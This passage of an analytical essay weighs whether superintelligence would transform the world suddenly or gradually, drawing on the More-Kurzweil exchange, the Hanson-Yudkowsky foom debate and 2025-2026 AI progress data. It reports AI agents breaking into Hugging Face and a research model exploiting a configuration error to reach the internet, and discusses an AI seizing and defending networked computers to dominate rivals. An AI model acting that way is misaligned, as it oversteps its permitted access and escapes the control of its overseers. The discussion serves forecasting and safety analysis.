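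The continuous view at least offers a reason for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. This loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes how AI could restore it. If machines can do people's work, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. According to an earlier analysis for the same grant-making organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation.

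If this account is right, the long acceleration of past growth is a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but it is not enough to predict it. Explosive growth depends on whether machines can replace workers throughout the economy, and on how fast people and machines can build more machines. A new sector that started at a millionth of the economy and doubled every two weeks could match the rest of the economy in about 40 weeks. If it had to wait for factories and power stations, and so doubled only every two years, it would need about 40 years.

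## Whether the rest of the world could change as fast as the machines

Max More based his case for a surge on delays of this kind. In the 1998 symposium he doubted Vinge's assumption that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He found it even harder to believe, as Vinge also assumed, that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks once superintelligence existed. Someone could accept everything Good and Yudkowsky said about self-improving machines and still share this second doubt, because it concerns the world outside the machine.

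### More's case for a surge

Max More wrote that the idea of an overnight transformation "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". He thought a superintelligence would still need money and the help of slower people and organisations, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He hoped to become superintelligent one day, but he did not think he could then change the world alone.

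Max More expected superintelligences to join the economy and accelerate it by speeding up other processes. The effect would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought a handful of very fast human-level minds would make little noticeable difference, while millions working together on science, technology and organisation would bring impressively fast improvements. Even then, he expected no discontinuity in progress. He did not think the old rules would disappear overnight, "or even within years".

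In his essay, he wrote that physical changes would take time unless mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. The argument therefore depends partly on which comes first. A superintelligence that had to order parts from existing suppliers would change the physical world more slowly than one that had capable robots and automatic factories from its first day.

Four years later, in his exchange with Kurzweil, More added the habits of people and organisations to his list of delays. He called psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers". In his work with businesses, he had often seen companies struggle to benefit from powerful new software because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives to suit it. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades after their introduction to have widespread effects.

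More had no formal model of these delays, but guessed that they might postpone the transition by two to twenty years. He expected human nature to slow change much less once people understood emotions and social processes well enough to adjust them, though he thought this would happen only when the singularity was very close. Kurzweil's equations might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages, when practice caught up with technology. This is rather hard to reconcile with the rest of More's view, because if inventions pile up unused for decades and people then adopt them all together, the last stage could be quite sudden.

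### The arithmetic of the slowest step

Suppose that a research project takes 100 weeks. People spend 95 of them on work that a machine can do 1,000 times faster, and the other five waiting for cells to grow in a dish. If the machine takes over that work, the 95 weeks shrink to about 16 hours, but the five weeks remain, so the project runs only about 20 times faster. A machine a million times faster than people would save only about another 16 hours, whereas halving the wait would almost double the project's speed.

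This supports More, but a twentyfold speed-up in everything would still fit a century of ordinary progress into about five years. The table shows the results for other amounts of slow work, assuming that machines do the rest 1,000 times faster.

| Share of the work that machines cannot speed up | Speed-up of the whole | Time for a century of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 years |
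| 20% | 5 times | 20 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 5 years |
| 1% | 91 times | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 10 weeks |

Even with no slow work, these machines would need about five weeks for the century, so a transformation within hours requires both much faster machines and almost no delays. More's surge, however, needs a fairly large share of slow work. If the share is 20 per cent, the century takes twenty years, which is a surge. If it is 1 per cent, most people would call the change sudden. Nobody knows the real share, which must differ greatly between proving theorems and building dams.

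The table also treats progress as a single chain of steps, whereas people do many things at once. Many machines could do more work at once, but this would not shorten any single chain. If doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug prevents dementia, machines could help them test a hundred drugs at once, but the results would still take five years.

In a message to the open discussion after the symposium, which Finney and colleagues reprint, Hal Finney suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. The result might be a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could carry out, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been one limit on economic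 growth. If he was right, machines that produced only ideas would add to a supply that was already plentiful.

### How the delays might shrink

Kurzweil replied to More that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, as measured by the time between a technology's invention and its use by a quarter of the US population. In the symposium, Sandberg had pointed to the same trend, giving the mobile phone as an example. Swedes had nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one, and it was no longer a sign of status.

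Kurzweil also denied that the slow parts of society hold back the fast ones. Some people still ploughed with oxen, he said, and this had not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. He also said that companies that failed to adapt would lose out to others. He was right that progress does not have to wait for everybody, but More's argument is about the slow steps that a process needs. Intel buys nothing from farmers with oxen, but it does depend on suppliers of machinery, chemicals and electricity, and a delay at any of these could hold up a chip factory.

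Vinge expected old equipment to become less of an obstacle to change. Advanced regions had sometimes fallen behind because they did not want to scrap what they had already paid for. He thought that in the next thirty years new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even where they had invested hugely in the old ones. He called this "throw-away" infrastructure and admitted that owners of the old kind might see it as a disaster. The idea works well for software, which people can download, but for railways or power grids it assumes a far quicker way of building than anyone has today.

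Bostrom claimed that the world could change radically even without nanotechnology, which avoids the problem of factories. He accepted that the Earth would not become a giant computer within a few days, but he thought radical change especially plausible if subjective experience and intelligent processing count among the important features of the world. If existing data centres began to run a billion artificial minds that had not existed a month before, the streets would look the same, yet machines might be doing most of the world's thinking. This would require enough existing computers, but no robots or molecular manufacturing. The claim covers only changes inside computers, which would not give anyone a new house or a cure for malaria.

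To change the physical world as quickly, a superintelligence would have to replace the slow steps or work around them. It might use simulations instead of most experiments, robots instead of builders, and new companies instead of old ones that refused to change. Chislenko saw limits to simulation in 1998. He wrote that computers can design things by trial and error, but that this is slow when each trial is slow, as with the control system of a spaceship. Safety requirements also slow such methods in nuclear power stations and heart surgery. A superintelligence might need far fewer trials than people do, but it would probably still need some.

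The pace of physical change would then depend on how quickly the new machines could make more machines. If robot factories and their suppliers need a year to double their capacity, a thousandfold expansion takes ten years, which is still a surge. Molecular manufacturing could be much faster. If a one-gram device could copy itself in an hour, and each copy could do the same, there would be about a million tonnes of devices after forty hours, unless they ran out of materials or energy first.

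Anyone who expects a superintelligence to rebuild the world within days must therefore assume that something like this device is possible, and that a superintelligence could design it largely by calculation and get the first one made with existing tools. Bostrom thought in 1998 that superintelligence would quickly lead to nanotechnology. Kurzweil's gradual version needs only that robotics and nanotechnology keep improving until the 2040s. More made an exception for nanotechnology that arrived before the superintelligence, but his surge also requires that a superintelligence could not invent it soon afterwards, and he gave no argument for that. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular assembler, so neither side can settle the point by experience.

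### What happened with computers and AI

More's best historical evidence was the long wait before computers in business clearly raised productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Electricity had followed a similar course, a comparison that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and leading critic of superintelligence forecasts, uses in slides for the World Bank. Factory owners at first simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

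These delays do not prove that companies will be as slow with superintelligence. Early computers were weak and expensive, so companies spent some of that time waiting for better ones. A superintelligence could also presumably advise a company on how to reorganise itself, which a computer of 1975 could not.

Figures on AI use give some support to both Kurzweil and More. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of US adults use generative AI, well above Kurzweil's mark of a quarter of the population. But they use it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which the slides estimate raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Kurzweil's measure counts the first use of a technology, while More was interested in the reorganisation that makes it profitable, which can take much longer.

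Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited US Census Bureau figures showing that about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. Half of all firms would use it by about 2029 if the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, or by about 2031 if it kept rising by the same number of points. Either pace would be gradual, though the figures don't distinguish a firm that has automated most of its research from one that occasionally uses a chatbot.

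Programming provides a more detailed test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who had started to use an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. The tools included ones that complete the line a programmer is typing, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a task alone. With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits (recorded sets of changes). Yet they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases.

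People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that its new users made about 23 per cent more commits in the long run. The effect of AI agents was several times larger. The contrast between commits and releases is also somewhat less stark than it looks. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, so the 30 per cent reflects only the other two kinds of tool.

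The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps during the first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. Better AI could improve the apps, but people would still have limited time to try them.

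Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that these two inputs replace each other very poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (0 would mean that people always need them in fixed proportions). With their fitted values, the standard formula for such a stage is:

*Y* = (0.75 × *X*^(−3) + 0.25 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

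Here *Y* is the output of the stage, *X* is the material it receives from the stage before, and *H* is the human effort put into it, all set to 1 before AI arrives. If *X* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to about 1.6. There are five stages between writing code and releasing it, and part of the gain is lost at each. On these numbers, infinitely fast code-writing would raise releases by less than 10 per cent if people did everything else as before. That is about as much as the developers gained from simple autocomplete.

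But agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20 per cent, more than the formula allows however fast the code is written, probably because they had also taken over some of the later stages. Demirer and colleagues say that the human bottleneck is moving along the chain as AI improves, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. More's argument holds as long as people have to do some of the necessary steps, but in software the number of such steps is already falling.

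Companies can also remove some of the delay themselves. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames ways of working that predate AI and recommends smaller teams that put more of their effort into merging and releasing software. This is very similar to More's diagnosis of the 1990s. It also means current figures may understate the eventual effect of today's AI, just as figures from 1985 understated the effect of the computer.

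Another study found a much smaller effect across programmers in general. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program that searched 30 million commits for Python functions written by AI. The paper estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of such functions in the United States, and that it raised the output of code by only 3.6 per cent.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument from outside transhumanism. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

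Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. They write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws may have to change, which often requires many people to act together. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this causes.

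More would agree with most of this, but he expected superintelligence and they do not. They regard the idea as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think self-improvement will not produce it, because a machine cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Narayanan's slides give one reason the outside world might slow the machines' improvement as well as their effects. AI has already learned from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so it can improve only as fast as people put it to use. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades.

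The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI soon takes over AI research, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about self-improvement. They replied that it was not crucial to their argument, since the obstacles were external. This reply is inadequate, because many of those obstacles are work that AI might be able to do. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their business. If AI could do these engineers' jobs, better AI would speed up diffusion. But AI still could not pass a law or approve a new system for air traffic control unless people gave it that authority.

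oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to another step. She accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is indeed what one would expect both from a normal technology and from one that later accelerates. Electric motors never helped to plan their own installation, while AI may do so. However, this shows only that the comparison with electricity might fail.

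It will take time to find out which of these views is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that many of the limits on AI's power should remain outside the AI. On this view, whether the transition is gradual depends partly on what people choose.

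### Slowing down on purpose

Gregory Benford wrote in the symposium that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, so faults and failures of power or support would interrupt any runaway process, even without the envy of the people left behind.

A resistive term prevents a singularity only if it grows faster than the feedback it opposes. In the equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*², for example, *W* becomes infinite after one time unit if it starts at 1. Subtracting 0.5*W* to represent friction only delays this until about 1.4 units. Subtracting 0.001*W*³ prevents it, and *W* levels off at 1,000. Ordinary breakdowns may not grow fast enough to prevent a singularity, but political resistance could, since people who tolerate a small disruption may fight a large one.

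More took such resistance seriously. David Brin had observed in the symposium that most human cultures vigorously suppressed individualism and progress, which threatened the stability their rulers depended on, and More worried that something similar could happen again. When Kurzweil challenged him, More said that a revolt was unlikely to stop progress everywhere but highly likely to stop it in particular places. Even a temporary delay there could lead to deaths, for example if religious conservatives held up stem-cell research.

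Kurzweil compared such obstacles to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. The dispute over stem cells had encouraged scientists to look for ways to turn one kind of cell directly into another without embryos, and he thought these methods would prove better. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into stem cells, which supports his view. But the restrictions applied to only one source of cells, so scientists were free to try others. If every country with large data centres stopped the training of advanced AI, the ban would be much harder to get around.

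Two pauses in OpenAI's training in 2026 offered a small test of this question. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said this pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported.

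The two pauses add up to 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year, and affected one company. Kurzweil could say that progress had hardly slowed. Max More could answer that a company with strong commercial reasons to hurry had stopped twice in two months, both times because its systems had become harder to control. If more capable systems cause more serious incidents, resistance might grow along with the technology, as Benford's argument requires.

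AI also helped end the September pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. Machines can therefore speed up even a slow step such as a safety check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and they had not verified the company's repairs. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if governments imposed a halt on every company and the companies wanted to go on.

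## Whether one AI could leap ahead of everyone else

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, its competitors could carry on. The pause probably did little harm to the company's position, because developers were taking months to improve their models. The decision would have been much harder if a company could get from human-level AI to superintelligence over a weekend, because a competitor that kept training might have gained a permanent lead over everyone else.

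Many forecasts of a sudden singularity suppose that one AI pulls ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with a tiny share of the world's resources, find a big innovation in AI software design, and then improve very quickly. According to Hanson's post *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky thought this likely even for a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement.

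Scenarios of a sudden singularity tend to have a single winner because a program can change in hours, much faster than the world's factories, laws and habits. A transformation that takes days is therefore easiest to imagine inside one machine, where rivals would have no time to copy it. Gradual scenarios usually have many developers advancing together. Each gets most of its knowledge from the others, so no single advance is large enough to give one developer a decisive lead.

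The whole economy could also change fast without a single winner. In Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode, output doubles every few weeks, and thousands of firms could share in the growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists both AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space among the dangers, so its forecast is compatible with either one winner or several competitors. A single winner could also emerge slowly. A company whose lead over its rivals grew by 20 per cent a year would be more than 200 times ahead after thirty years, without a sudden jump in any year.

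### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, on their shared blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI could leap ahead of everyone else. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid improvement of itself. They also debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki page, which has the same title as the book.

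Hanson expected faster change than *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests. It describes him as expecting gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with people inventing one technology after another over decades or centuries. But in one post, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson predicted an economy that doubled every month whatever the next big invention was, whether a series of drugs that each added five IQ points or a superintelligence that rewrote itself. Yudkowsky thought a month was far too short for the drugs and far too long for the superintelligence. Hanson replied that he had made an overall estimate without knowing which invention would come next. Both men therefore thought very fast change was possible, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would start in one place and stay there.

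Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was one of the few people to understand so early what computers could do, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

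Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled in time to see a modern computer. He argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained great power from tools that improved one another, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be different.

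### A mind that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. He thought it was a mistake to compare the mouse to something like a bigger prefrontal cortex.

He based this on a distinction between the things a process improves and the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. People invented science and passed it on, but every scientist still has roughly the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky called the process that does the improving a protected level, which its products have mostly been unable to change. He said a few inventions had changed it slightly, including cells and sex in biology and writing and science in human history, and that everything went faster after each one. An AI able to redesign itself completely would have no protected level. Its progress would be either flat or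 explosive, depending on whether it was good enough at redesign to cross a threshold.

He illustrated how sharp such a threshold can be with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. Fermi calculated that the reactor would cross this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the control rod far enough out, the average was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off.

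The comparison to a nuclear reactor shows how steady work can have an abrupt result. Yudkowsky called it inexact, since a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It also does not show whether one AI could leap ahead of everyone else, because other people can stack graphite and uranium too, and running a reactor does not make it better at building reactors.

Hanson instead challenged the historical evidence. If changes to the protected level matter most, the greatest accelerations should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted. The later record supported Yudkowsky even less. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farming much. Scientific thinking had appeared and disappeared in many places before industry. Hanson guessed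 that industry depended on networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. He said farming might lead to surplus crops, then to tax collectors, cities and writing, so that an ordinary invention reached the protected level indirectly. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the protected level to cause an acceleration if such changes had not caused the past ones. The question is fair, and it means Yudkowsky has no precedent for his forecast. It does not refute the forecast, because no past change removed the protected level completely.

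Hanson also remarked that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it. This objection has become stronger since 2008. Yudkowsky imagined a machine improving its source code, but most of what a modern language model can do depends on billions of numbers set by training, and neither the model nor its makers can simply read them and put in better ones. A model can help train a better successor, but it needs experiments and computing power to do so, just as its makers do.

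### The step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's best-known example was the human brain. By his figures, people and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago. In an imaginary dialogue, a sceptic who has only ever observed evolution argues that chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good as people at exchanging ideas. Chimpanzees are far worse than that, so the sceptic would have failed to predict the most important event in the planet's recent history.

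He guessed that one improvement had led to another. Apes that could model other minds might have become better at modelling their own, which might have made language possible, and language brought politics and increased the reward for outwitting rivals. Selection pressure did not have to increase. People "fell up the stairs", as he put it, while chimpanzees never began this series of improvements. He admitted that nobody could tell the order of these changes from fossils.

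Hanson accepted that people had left chimpanzees behind, but he argued that the gap stayed open because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy the improvement. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the lead an innovator can gain. He asked what would stop AIs from copying one another in the same way.

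Yudkowsky replied that a person cannot install a better cortex, so even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, people could not use them. This explains how AIs as a group might outrun people, but Hanson had asked how one AI could outrun the other AIs, and he said so in his next comment.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the example itself. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can beat them at some video games, including ones with complex mazes. According to the research Vinding summarises, people are distinctive because they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate closely within their own group. All three help people pool what they know. Hanson made a similar argument in the 1998 symposium, crediting humanity's growth to language combined with many practical skills, which together let innovations spread.

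On this account, humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees when they began to share knowledge, and a person who grew up alone would not outdo chimpanzees by much. Language models start with a large part of that shared knowledge because they learn from human writing, so they cannot make the same step again. They might make a new one, because a company can train a model once and run a million copies that all know the same things, which no human community can do. A rival's models would not have this knowledge unless the company shared it or someone leaked it. Trade secrets could then shut out rivals as the species boundary shut out chimpanzees, although trade secrets are far easier to breach.

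### Deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky also expected large jumps from single ideas. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. In a parable, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers, without ever evolving a general ability to add. Someone who understands addition can solve all of those problems. He thought programmers with such an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it, and that an AI would make a similar jump when it learned to do AI theory itself.

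Hanson agreed that insights exist but thought that only a few were broad. He thought a broad one would give a lasting advantage, but most progress would come from the accumulation of a great many narrow ones. Both ideas have some support in the recent history of AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about as broad an insight as the field has had. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. Goertzel says that scientific breakthroughs in general upset the state of the art, and then much of the field turns to exploiting them.

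The transformer shows that a deep insight need not produce a single winner, but its inventors published it. A company that expected its next idea to lead to superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep that idea secret.

### Copying, trade and the leader's advantage

Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the others, including unequal resources, earlier wins that help a competitor win again, and products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and the need to buy from one another keep competitors close together. He accepted that an innovator may have won outright before, since the present form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. But farming and industry produced much smaller differences between competitors, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

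Yudkowsky agreed with everything on the list and added to it. One addition was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Another was that some resources can have only one owner. Anyone can copy a good design, but an AI that seized the Internet's badly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

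Shulman described how a lead could feed on itself. Suppose that one project is the first to run copies of human brains on computers for less than the wages of its own engineers. It can then use copies of its best engineers to make the copies cheaper still. If *s* is the project's knowledge, *h* its hardware and *e*(*s*) the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

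Shulman argued that the improvements might peter out with little hardware but would explode with a lot. The equation doesn't quite support this, because more hardware only makes the same progress happen faster. If progress would slow down with ten computers, it would also slow down with a thousand, but a hundred times sooner. The speed could still matter a great deal to competitors, since a project that a government suddenly gave a thousand times as much hardware would get through three years of such work in about a day.

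Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. A profitable product makes a firm rich, but other rich people can fund research too, and every copy that the firm uses itself is one it cannot rent out. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed. Shulman answered that the first firm would have knowledge its rivals lacked and would lose that advantage by selling, so it would do better to wait and improve its product in secret. AI companies now both sell access to their models and use newer ones in their own research before releasing them.

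Hanson also expected AIs to trade instead of fighting. Economists have long argued that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each does what it is comparatively good at. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue uses this argument to predict that people will trade ideas with chimpanzees. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth. Trade therefore protects the weaker party only while it has something worth trading for, and the theory does not show that the stronger party will prefer trading to taking.

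### Sandberg's race between invention and copying

Ten years earlier, in the 1998 symposium, Sandberg had asked what determines whether differences between groups grow. If technological change builds on itself and moves faster than knowledge spreads, he wrote, the gaps will widen, and exponential growth will widen them exponentially. Publication, trade and imitation tend to narrow the gaps. The outcome therefore depends on how fast groups invent compared with how fast others copy them.

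If a follower always has what the leader had a fixed time ago, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of (that delay ÷ the leader's doubling time).

| Time in which ability doubles | Lead if copying takes four months | Lead if copying takes one month | Lead if copying takes one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
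| One month | 16 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| One week | About 170,000 times | 20 times | 2 times |

If ability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind is only modestly weaker than the leader. If ability began to double every week, the same delay would leave the follower hopelessly outmatched, even if the leader kept its secrets no longer than before. Yudkowsky's forecast could therefore hold even if copying continued, while Hanson's requires copying to speed up roughly as much as invention does. Sandberg thought that greater intelligence would strongly increase growth and might strongly increase diffusion too, but he did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

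He also expected small groups to stay close to the rest because a project needs specialists in more and more fields as knowledge grows, and a small group cannot get far ahead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lay somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. AI could undermine this argument, because a company with a capable enough model could run a copy for every speciality. The company would still need chips, electricity and people to build things.

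Some participants in discussions of the singularity expected a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg set demanding conditions for this. The technology must be impossible to stop by any other, including simple hiding and infiltration. Its owner must be able to detect attempts to develop a rival technology and be far enough ahead to prevent them. The owner must also be willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. He thought superintelligence would probably not meet these conditions, because there would be earlier research, early prototypes and competing groups.

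His example was nuclear weapons. The United States had them first but could not control their development worldwide, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. This was partly because the American government did not use its monopoly to stop rivals. Miller reminded Hanson in 2008 that John von Neumann had advocated attacking the Soviet Union first. A superintelligence might also search for secret laboratories and design its own successor, which a bomb cannot do. The example shows that having a powerful weapon first is not enough for lasting dominance, but it is weaker evidence about having a superintelligence first.

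Bostrom leaned toward the opposite view in the same symposium. When he raised the possibility of several independent, competing agents, he added in brackets that he suspected there might not be several, but he gave no reason there.

To dominate, an AI would also need its greater intelligence to give it a large advantage over everyone else. Some critics doubt that it would, because they think the world is too complicated for anyone to predict far ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people are close to them. Its main evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best amateurs did better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. These amateurs' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' 100 days ahead.

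If some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others, a machine might forecast further still. But the same paper reports that people become expert only where they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and intelligence analysts often don't. An AI planning to outmanoeuvre every government would have had little practice. The paper concludes only that an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks, not that one probably will.

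### Progress and leads so far

The record of AI progress offers a partial test of these arguments. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A newer Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Public models have therefore improved faster since 2024, but at a roughly steady pace.

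METR's time horizons have grown more dramatically. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR's January figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so this measure might not show it if a model did leap far ahead.

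No developer has kept a long lead. By one count, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have been roughly four months behind the best closed ones. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026 with 53 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed them with 58 before the end of the month.

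This is much closer to what Hanson described than to a machine in a basement. Several companies use similar methods, learn from one another and need enormous data centres, so an unnoticed team with a cheap computer is now far less likely to win. A large company with secret models could more plausibly leap ahead, and public rankings leave those models out. METR's study inside Anthropic included such models and found that progress had sped up.

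Scores on single tests have sometimes risen far more abruptly than the indexes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September, less than six months after the release. At its usual pace, the Epoch index would have risen by about seven points in that time.

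One explanation is that when a task has many steps, a model's score can leap because it has become more reliable at each step. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves 0.5 per cent of such puzzles, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time solves 61 per cent. An index that averages many tests shows a much smaller rise. If one test in forty rises by 62 points and each of the others by one, the average rises by only two and a half.

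The software around the model also affects the score. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working context. Developers may also have worked harder on this kind of problem once the test was public, which would raise this score more than others.

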